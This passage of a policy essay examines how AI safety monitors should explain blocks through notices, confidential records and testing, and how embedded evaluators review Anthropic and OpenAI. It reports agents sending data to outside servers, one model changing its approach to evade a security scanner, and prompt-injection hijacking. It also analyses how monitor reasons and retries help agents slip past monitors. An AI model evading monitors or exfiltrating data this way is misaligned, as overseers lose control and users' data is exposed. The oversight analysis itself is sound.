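OpenAI also faced complaints about hidden switching in September 2025, when users noticed that ChatGPT had begun moving some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That is weaker than a notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. OpenAI has since disclosed more in some products. When an agent is paused, for example, a ChatGPT user can often open and read the findings.

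In its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI said it would email a warning to organizations that repeatedly sent high-risk requests to GPT-5 through its API, then usually wait seven days before cutting off their access. A warning like this gives a legitimate company time to find the customer or bug responsible. It would also give a malicious organization another week of access, so it suits cases where a monitor blocks the dangerous answers in the meantime.

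According to its documentation, also as of 2025, Google's Gemini API gave developers more detail than Anthropic did. For harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, a response could include a rating of how likely the text was to be harmful, from negligible to high, and developers could choose the level at which blocking began. An attacker can use such ratings to see whether a rewording brings him closer to passing, even while the monitor still blocks him. But Google did not let developers adjust its protections against the most serious harms, such as those to children. This fits the break-even calculation, which supports giving more detail where a missed case does less harm.

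Both companies let users appeal account suspensions. Appeals matter most in these cases because a suspended user may lose her stored work and can't simply rephrase a question.

### Statements of reasons in the EU

The largest collection of explanations for automated moderation comes from social networks and online shops. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies that host users' content to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict that content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, cutting off payments for it, and suspending the user's account.

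The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term that the content violated, and why. It must also disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision, and explain how to challenge the outcome. The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and give the user enough information to challenge the decision effectively. This standard is more practical than requiring a fixed number of factors. For an AI monitor, the test would be whether a blocked toxicologist knows enough to contest the block.

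Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, mostly spam from bots and fake accounts. Spammers can test thousands of variations, and explaining each block would help them get past the filter. But a small shop that a filter mistakes for a spammer gets no explanation either.

An AI company could borrow this exception for attempts to copy a model, which typically involve huge numbers of requests. It wouldn't work for biology, because a dangerous question about a pathogen may arrive only once, from an ordinary account, and look like a student's.

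Online platforms, except small ones, must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.58 billion decisions that eight social networks reported over eight months around the 2024 European elections. It found little sign that the networks had changed their moderation for the elections. The networks may not have changed it, or the entries may be too crude to show a change.

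Other studies suggest that many entries are not very informative. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) examined 156 million statements from the first two months. One of the most common reasons given was that content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, which could describe almost anything a platform doesn't want. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, though part of that gap may be due to differences in what each company counts as a decision.

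Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, compared 353 million entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. The database doesn't include the posts, so they couldn't check whether a given post deserved removal. Even billions of such entries are nearly useless for testing whether the platforms' reasons are true, though they are good for finding odd patterns.

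Appeals provide better evidence about mistakes. Except on small platforms, the act gives users at least six months to complain for free, and platforms can't rely on software alone to decide the complaints. The Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. Users can also take a case to an outside dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

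These rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because users choose which decisions to appeal. If a platform makes 10,000 decisions, users appeal 100 and it reverses 30, the number of mistakes could be 30 or 3,000. But tens of millions of reversals show that appeals can correct decisions on a scale that a feedback button alone doesn't.

It is harder to tell how much the explanations contributed, because the act introduced detailed reasons and new rights to challenge decisions at the same time. Reversals may result more from the right to appeal than from the quality of the reasons. The database also doesn't record how many people used the reason they were given to disguise a banned post and repost it.

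## What outside reviewers of AI monitors are shown

A reviewer working inside an AI company could compare a monitor's stated reasons with the requests it blocked, which researchers using the EU's database cannot do. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such reviewers in the fall of 2026. Most study how models behave during training and when the companies' staff use them, and few will look at blocked customer requests.

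### Anthropic's resident evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks. A month later the company gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to resident bank examiners. The METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team.

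Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to study the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

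In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered much less to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The difference is probably due to the subject, since competitors would want to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A report on monitors would also need some redactions, but mainly to keep information from attackers.

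METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, but effective challenge also requires enough standing to get something changed, which is harder to see from outside.

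METR's access probably extends to the logs of monitors that watch Anthropic's own agents, and METR had tested part of that system earlier in the year. Amodei's pledge assigns evaluators to check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models and their training, but not to decide whether the company wrongly blocked a particular customer. The consulting firm Accenture may deal more directly with customers' problems, because its work for Anthropic includes testing model safeguards.

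Anthropic provides METR's team with equipment and workspace, and METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments in August. Accenture's arrangement is more commercial. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but an investment of that size gives it something to lose if it publishes an embarrassing report. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

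### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside organizations and lists monitoring systems among the things they may examine. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Main task | Material it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Find misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
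| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs | Models' internal activity |

METR and Apollo can therefore see at least some monitor records. But the initial assessments cover models in training and internal use, so they don't cover a case where ChatGPT blocked a toxicologist.

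OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was offline for a weekend. If Apollo can verify this from the logs, it can report the outage, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the outage, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

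The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are stricter. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will get the full report. Transluce can publicly report which access requests OpenAI turned down. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

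OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a monitor's blind spots, but the delay needs a deadline, or a company could postpone a report by never finishing the repair.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers found the program much weaker than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

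### Agent monitoring and safety cases

In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a METR review published the same month, found gaps in the coverage of the system as it stood in July. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors.

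OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, requires the company to review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to defend. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it.

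1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency toward it.
3. Models never attempted it while the company was using them internally.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Monitors supply much of the evidence for the third claim. Suppose a monitor covers all of the agents' work, catches 80% of attempts, and has flagged none. If models had made three independent attempts, the chance of missing all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The clean record would then be strong evidence. But if the monitor covers only half of the work, it catches only 40% of attempts, and the chance of missing all three rises to 0.6³, or about 22%. A reviewer who receives only the alerts can't tell the two cases apart. She also needs records of what the monitor covered and tests of how much it misses.

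Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits too early. Companies usually don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Safety cases could help with the first problem by forcing companies to state their claims. But Cotra argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and a safety case doesn't solve that problem if its evidence stays secret.

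### What the law requires

Most of the access described so far is voluntary. The main laws require AI companies to publish policies, keep records and report serious incidents, but none requires a reason for each verdict by a safety monitor. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarize the state laws.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
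|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, record and report serious incidents |
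| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 | Keep automatic logs, report serious incidents, explain certain decisions |

SB 53 mentions monitoring in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A monitor wrongly blocking 5,000 customers would not count as such an incident. The law also lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

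An auditor carrying out one of the Illinois audits might examine monitor logs. But the auditor would be assessing the company, and wouldn't owe an explanation to anyone a monitor had blocked.

In Europe, the duties to keep logs and explain decisions apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. A company that provides a high-risk system will generally have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If an employer rejects someone based on such a system's output, and the decision significantly affects her, she can ask what role the system played. A monitor that blocks chemistry questions in a chatbot is not normally high-risk, so the chatbot's users have no such right.

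The GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case could matter more. If a monitor automatically closed an account that someone relied on for her living, she might persuade a court that the decision affected her as seriously as a refused contract. Blocking a single question probably wouldn't be serious enough.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Anthropic's comparison fits the seating arrangements better than the legal ones.

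| | US bank examiners | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Law | Agreement with the company |
| Access | The bank's books and records, with power to question staff under oath | Whatever the company has agreed to |
| Confidentiality | The regulator controls the examination report | The evaluator publishes, and the company can redact |
| Independence | The bank can't pick its examiners, who may not own its shares | The company chooses the evaluator and sometimes approves its staff |
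| Sanctions | Regulators can issue orders, impose fines and remove managers | The evaluator can complain to executives or the board, or publish its criticism |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it.

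The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging report, though it would have to explain that decision to the public and to the other companies that made similar promises. Social ties are also a problem, but legal powers don't necessarily solve it. Dozens of OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan while the trader known as the London Whale was building his positions. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had failed to follow up.

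METR publishes its conclusions, so anyone can compare them with Anthropic's. In this respect the AI arrangements are better than bank examination, where reports are normally secret and a depositor can't read what examiners thought of her bank's models.

### Accountability without a reason for the user

Confidential reviewers can answer questions that would be dangerous to answer fully in public. For example, a reviewer could run Anthropic's biology classifier from before and after the August update on the same secret test cases, and publish only whether the miss rate had risen. This would give the public independent evidence while revealing very little to attackers. A reviewer could have used the same approach to check the claim that Fable 5's hidden limit would have very few false positives.

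These checks would have to continue as the monitors change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that include internal agent monitoring, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. By contrast, OpenAI's pilot with Transluce lasts only six weeks, and its pilot with Apollo lasts only four months.

A person blocked by a monitor gains very little directly from outside review. If a reviewer samples 200 of the 5,100 flags in the earlier example, about 196 will be false alarms, and finding them is useful for improving the monitor. But the toxicologist doesn't know whether her request was in the sample, and she can't tell the reviewer that she works at a hospital. Like a bank customer with a SAR on file, she has to trust somebody else to look at the evidence. Even a reviewer who thinks the block was wrong may have no power to lift it.

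Companies can also limit a review's effect by ignoring it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The Illinois audits will at least make review mandatory, but a large developer could still receive a critical review and leave its monitor unchanged.

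## Applying the three duties to a safety monitor

Suppose an engineer asks her company's coding agent to share a folder of test results with a contractor. The upload to the company's shared drive fails, so the agent tries to send the folder to an outside server. One of the folder's 14 files is a list of customers. A monitor blocks the transfer before any files leave the company.

In a similar case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and a coding agent then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The company's monitor stopped the agent.

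The block doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake, whether text it read hijacked it (prompt injection), or whether the engineer is stealing customer data. A notice is most useful for a mistake, and a confidential record for theft.

### The notice

Under a credit-style rule, the company would have to give the engineer the principal reasons for the block. The notice might read:

> At 2:07 p.m. your coding agent tried to upload the folder "test-results" to the outside server harbor-3. We blocked the upload, and no files left the company. Harbor-3 is not on the company's list of approved servers, and the file "customers" contains names and email addresses. Either reason is enough to block the upload. You can go ahead once you remove the customer file and the security team approves harbor-3. If you think we made a mistake, you can reply to this notice and a person will review the block.

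The notice has to state that either reason alone is enough to block the upload because, as Arunkumar found, someone can fix the problem described in a true reason and still be refused. If the notice listed only the server, the engineer might get harbor-3 approved and then have the upload blocked again because of the customer file.

Claude Code's real notices are much shorter. The engineer would see the name of the rule that the monitor matched, "Data Exfiltration" (taking data out without permission). This is probably too vague by the standards of credit law, since it doesn't show whether the server or the file was the problem. But Anthropic's documentation explains how to open the full blocked command and print the wording of the rule. It also gives different remedies for different causes. She can add a server she needs regularly to a trusted list, or tell the agent explicitly that she wants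 a one-off action.

Leaks are an exception, because the engineer can't clear them by approving them. To go ahead anyway, she would have to leave the monitored mode or run the command herself. The monitor therefore protects the company from its agent much better than from its engineer.

A notice should also distinguish a verdict from a failure to reach one. Claude Code uses a different message when the monitor gave no usable answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to a similar monitor for its coding agent Codex, says the agent is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. An engineer who learns that the monitor reached no verdict has no reason to change her files.

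### The confidential record

Now suppose the security team learns that the engineer has resigned to join a competitor. It has some reason to suspect her, so under a SAR-style rule it would write a report and keep the report secret from her. The narrative might read:

> The engineer asked the agent to share test results with a contractor. At 2:05 p.m. the upload to the shared drive failed. At 2:07 the agent tried to send the same folder to harbor-3, a server the engineer had not mentioned. The folder contained a list of 2,300 customers, which the contractor did not need. The agent had read no outside text during the session, so hijacking is unlikely. The engineer leaves on December 18 to join a competitor. We found no earlier attempts to send customer data out of the company, and the drive failure may explain the agent's choice of server.

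The company would also keep the blocked command, the rule the command matched, the monitor's version and score, and a log of what the agent did next. It could still tell the engineer the facts, as a bank can tell a customer, so it could give her notice.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that such a record must let an auditor establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the company requires approval before customer data leaves, but its records have no field for approvals, no other logging will show whether an agent broke the rule.

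In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log of sent emails would show only the approved version, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed the problem or found a way around the check. The record therefore has to include blocked attempts and retries.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds to the list the instruction behind the action, the chain of permissions and the approval status, with sensitive inputs redacted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would have the agent's developer build the logging and the company using the agent protect the logs and respond to alerts.

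Three drafts also propose a standard format for agents' records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) would require each entry to include the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a code computed from the previous entry. If someone altered an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for agents' conversations. A third draft, on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, covers agents that work across several organizations, each of which would keep its own records. None of the three is a standard yet. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed.

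A company that controls the whole log can still rewrite it and recompute every code in the chain. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, therefore wants somebody independent to hold the evidence. A cheaper method is to deposit the latest code with an outsider every day, which would expose later changes but not anything the company never logged. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes, does not require cryptographic protection.

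It also matters where the log is stored. By default, Codex keeps its reviewing agent's transcripts in a folder on the user's machine. An engineer can easily use them to find out why her agent keeps getting blocked, but they are poor evidence against her because she could edit or delete them.

### The periodic test

A model-risk rule would require no explanation of this particular block. The company would instead have to show how well the monitor handles uploads in general. A test plan might have five steps:

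1. Run 1,000 attempts to leak data, using methods the monitor's developers have not seen, and count the misses.
2. Run 5,000 ordinary uploads from real work and count the wrongful blocks.
3. After each blocked leak, let an agent try twice more. Give it no reason, the name of the rule or the full notice, and compare how many leaks get through.
4. Follow the notice's advice in 200 wrongful blocks and check whether the upload then passes.
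5. Before any major change, run the old and new versions on the same cases.

People who don't work on the monitor would set the pass marks in advance, and they would need the power to delay a launch. The third step would measure how much a reason helps someone evade the monitor, beyond what they learn from being blocked. This amount had to be assumed in the break-even calculation.

Companies have done parts of this. In March, Anthropic reported that its monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, so the true rate for attempts like these is probably between 4% and 7%. Apollo Research later tested the monitor before and after Anthropic strengthened it, using attacks the company never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These new failures would not have been visible in an overall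 miss rate.

In another outside test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with the monitor. But the attacks came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times, so they may amount to only 72 independent cases. In that case, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

The table answers the five comparison questions for the blocked upload.

| | Credit-style notice | SAR-style record | Model-risk test |
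|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | The engineer, with a short version for the agent | The company's security team | Independent reviewers |
| How specific is it? | Names the server, the file and each sufficient reason | Full sequence of events, with evidence | Error rates for each type of leak and upload |
| When does it come? | Agent at once, engineer within minutes | Days later, if a person finds grounds for suspicion | Before launch, after major changes and at regular intervals |
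| What stays secret? | The score, the threshold and any investigation | The whole record, from both engineer and agent | The test cases and details of misses |
| Who checks it? | A person who can lift the block | An auditor, since no agency collects such reports | An outside evaluator |

### When the reader is an AI agent

The agent being monitored is often the first to receive the monitor's reason, and it can try something else within seconds, whereas a refused borrower gets one letter and has weeks to think about it.

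Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, compared two ways of telling an agent that its action had been blocked. Five open models worked on customer service tasks while a monitor checked each action against formal rules. In some runs, the agent learned only that its action had not gone through. In others, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint. With reasons, blocked actions fell from 983 to 719, and the number that the agents corrected rose from 34 to 48. The agents completed 70.9% of tasks with reasons and 68.9% without, compared with 72.7% with no monitor.

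An AI judge also looked for violations of the written policy, including parts that the formal rules didn't cover. It found violations in 6.5% of sessions with reasons and 5.6% of those without. The gap is small and the judge is imprecise, but one would expect a gap in this direction if some agents used the reasons to satisfy the formal rules without respecting their purpose.

In this system, an agent can't get approval just by claiming that the customer agreed, because the monitor looks up the approval and the account data in records that the agent can't write to. Telling the agent that "the customer has not confirmed" is then fairly safe, since the agent can fix the problem only by asking the customer. In the upload example, "harbor-3 is not approved" is also a safe reason if the agent can't edit the list of approved servers. "The file contains email addresses" is riskier, because the agent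 can change the file.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested full reasons, a generic refusal and a silent refusal on 70 cases, and found that reasons helped agents recover without weakening security. But the users in these cases were honest, and the attackers had written their instructions in advance. An agent that was itself trying to get around the monitor could make more use of the reasons.

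OpenAI's agents also receive a reason when the monitor denies an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the monitor reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of these seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. OpenAI tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, interrupts it after repeated denials, and watches for attempts to game the monitor.

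The last precaution is necessary because an agent that passes on its second try may have either found a safer action or disguised the blocked one better, and someone has to compare the two attempts to tell which. In July, Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reported that an OpenAI model changed its approach to avoid a security scanner after the scanner blocked one of its attempts.

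The number of times an agent can retry may matter more than whether the monitor gives reasons. Suppose a monitor misses 5.7% of leak attempts, and each try is independent. An agent has a 16% chance of getting a leak through in three tries and a 69% chance in 20. If giving a reason doubled the miss rate on every try after the first, the chance over three tries would rise to 26%, still far below the 69% for 20 tries without reasons. Real retries aren't independent, but a company worried that reasons will help agents get past the monitor should limit retries first.

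The agent and the engineer should therefore get different notices. The agent needs the name of the rule, an instruction not to seek another route, and the option of asking the engineer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code usually gives the agent only the name of the rule. The engineer should get the full notice directly from the monitor, because the agent may omit or misstate something when relaying it.

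She also needs a way to overrule the monitor without giving the agent permission for anything else. Codex lets a user approve one exact action for a single retry, but the monitor reviews the retry and can still refuse it. The confidential record should be kept where neither she nor the agent can read it. Claude Code's monitor stops agents from altering session transcripts but not from reading them, so anything written there could reach the agent.

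### Speed and the missing authority

A lender has up to 30 days to explain a refusal. Nian and colleagues describe a monitor that takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action and write a signed record. Nobody can compose an individual explanation in that time, so the reason given to the agent has to be a label or a template. The notice to the engineer can take a few minutes, and a review by a person can take days.

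FinCEN is harder to replace. No agency collects reports from safety monitors, so the record about the engineer would stay with a company that may prefer to keep the matter quiet. If another company had blocked a similar upload by her the year before, neither company would know about the other's case. An agency could connect the two cases, but it would also hold files on people who had done nothing wrong.

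The volume of reports would depend on the threshold. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to human reviewers, or about seven a day. Many of those came from OpenAI's own tests. An agency could easily handle seven reports a day from each large company. But OpenAI faced no penalty for setting the threshold too high, whereas banks face penalties for missing a report and file millions of them.

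### What notices and records cost

A simple monitor adds a delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, which is very little next to the seconds a model takes to respond. A monitor that is itself a language model is slower and needs more computing. Claude Code's monitor may send part of the session to another model for each check, and on some business accounts these checks count toward the customer's usage.

Storage is manageable if the company saves the full context only for flagged verdicts. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000,000 verdicts a day and 5,000 of them are flags. A 5-kilobyte record of every verdict would take 5 gigabytes a day. Saving the full context for every verdict, at 400 kilobytes each, would take 400 gigabytes a day, or about 146 terabytes a year. Saving it only for the flags would take 2 gigabytes a day.

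Privacy is a bigger problem, because a complete record of the blocked upload would contain the customer list, making the log another copy of the data the monitor was protecting. The company could instead store a fingerprint of each file, a short code that can later confirm which file it was without revealing the contents. Even then, anyone who stole the log would have thousands of examples of what the monitor blocks and why.

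FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a proposal from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, addresses this with four levels of record-keeping. At the lowest level, a company keeps almost nothing, because a leak would do more harm than the records would do good. At the highest, for uses such as high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, it keeps detailed reasoning and protects the log against tampering. Whichever level the company chooses, it has to write down why.

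FINOS recommends the lowest level for software development with code reviews, among other uses. That level works for code changes because a colleague will read them before anyone uses them, but it wouldn't work for the blocked upload, which a code review would not catch.

Staff are probably the largest expense. Reviewing 5,000 flags a day at five minutes each takes about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing a 5% sample takes about 21 hours, or three people. The sample is a good way to measure the monitor's false alarms, but it will miss most offenders. If about 100 of the 5,000 flags are correct, as in the earlier example, the sample will include only about five of them.

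A company could review every flag that might lead to a suspension or a police report, and sample the rest. With 100 serious flags a day, this would take about 29 hours of work daily, or four people.

### Matching the duties to the verdicts

Two factors that Morrison Foerster lists for bank examiners, a decision's consequences and whether anyone can reverse it, are also useful for sorting a monitor's verdicts.

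| Verdict | Cost of a mistake | Notice | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked message | Usually small, since the user can reword or go elsewhere | Policy category, at once | Basic log, with a sample for review |
| Stopped agent | Half-finished work, sometimes expensive to repair | Specific reasons and a list of what the agent had changed | Everything the agent did around the block |
| Suspended account | Lost access to work, and perhaps income | Specific reasons and an appeal to a person | Evidence and the reviewer's reasons |
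| Flag sent to police | An investigation that nobody can fully undo | None while secrecy is needed | SAR-style report, approved by a person |

Periodic testing suits all four verdicts, because the company can do it without telling users anything that would help them evade the monitor.

Blocking a message justifies only a short notice. Keeping a detailed record of every blocked message would mean storing many private conversations to correct small mistakes. The notice can be more specific for harmless subjects, but may have to be vaguer for pathogens.

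A stopped agent is different because somebody has to deal with what it left unfinished. If the agent had already deleted the old version of a database when the monitor stopped it, the operator needs to know about the deletion more urgently than she needs to know which rule applied.

Suspending an account is the closest match to refusing a loan. The decision lasts, it affects an identifiable person, and the company has time to prepare an explanation. The user can't use that explanation to try again a few seconds later, as they could after a blocked message. If the company suspects a serious crime, it can do as banks do and give the user the facts without mentioning an investigation.

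A flag should never go to the police automatically, because most flags for rare harms are false alarms. A person should first examine the evidence and write down why it is suspicious. Since the suspect can't contest a report she doesn't know about, an outside reviewer should regularly check a sample of these reports.

The blocked upload needs only a notice and a short record unless the company comes to suspect the engineer. Wrongly blocking it would delay her by a few minutes, while wrongly allowing it could expose 2,300 customers permanently. That is a good reason for the monitor to err toward blocking, and for the company to explain the block well enough that she can quickly correct a mistake.

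### Law, voluntary practice or neither

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that the people with the most at stake have the least bargaining power. A suspended user can't make an AI company explain itself, and the victims of a missed attack may not be its customers. The company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. It may also be the only party that can produce the records in a dispute, which is why FINOS wants outsiders to be able to verify logs without special access to the company's systems.

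The best counterargument is that banks filed useless reports to protect themselves from penalties, and examiners turned flexible guidance into routine paperwork. A law that specified every field of a monitor's notice could be obsolete before it took effect. These objections are weaker against a law covering only suspensions, police reports and independent tests, because companies could carry these out in different ways as their monitors changed.

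The case for leaving this to companies is strongest for coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI already return reasons to the agent and give users some way to respond to a block, without a law requiring it. OpenAI also publishes its monitor's policy with the source code of Codex, and Claude Code's users can print the default rules. Business customers want these features and can switch to a competitor if they don't get them.

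However, a company can also loosen its safeguards whenever it likes. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended session after repeated blocks. Its current documentation says that in such sessions only the blocked action is stopped and the agent keeps working. There may be good reasons for this, since ending a long job over a few false alarms wastes work. But it also removes the limit on retries in sessions that nobody is watching. A company may also prefer not to tell users about a safeguard at all, as with Fable 5's hidden limit.

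Someone who opposes any duty could argue that most wrongful blocks are trivial. Anthropic says that its coding agent usually has to retry only once after a false positive. The opponent could add that records can leak, reasons can help attackers, and paperwork takes time away from improving the monitor. These arguments are persuasive for blocked messages, but much less so for someone who has lost her account or been reported to the police, because she can't fix the mistake by trying again. They also aren't good arguments against testing, since a company that doesn't measure its monitor's mistakes can't know whether the monitor is improving.
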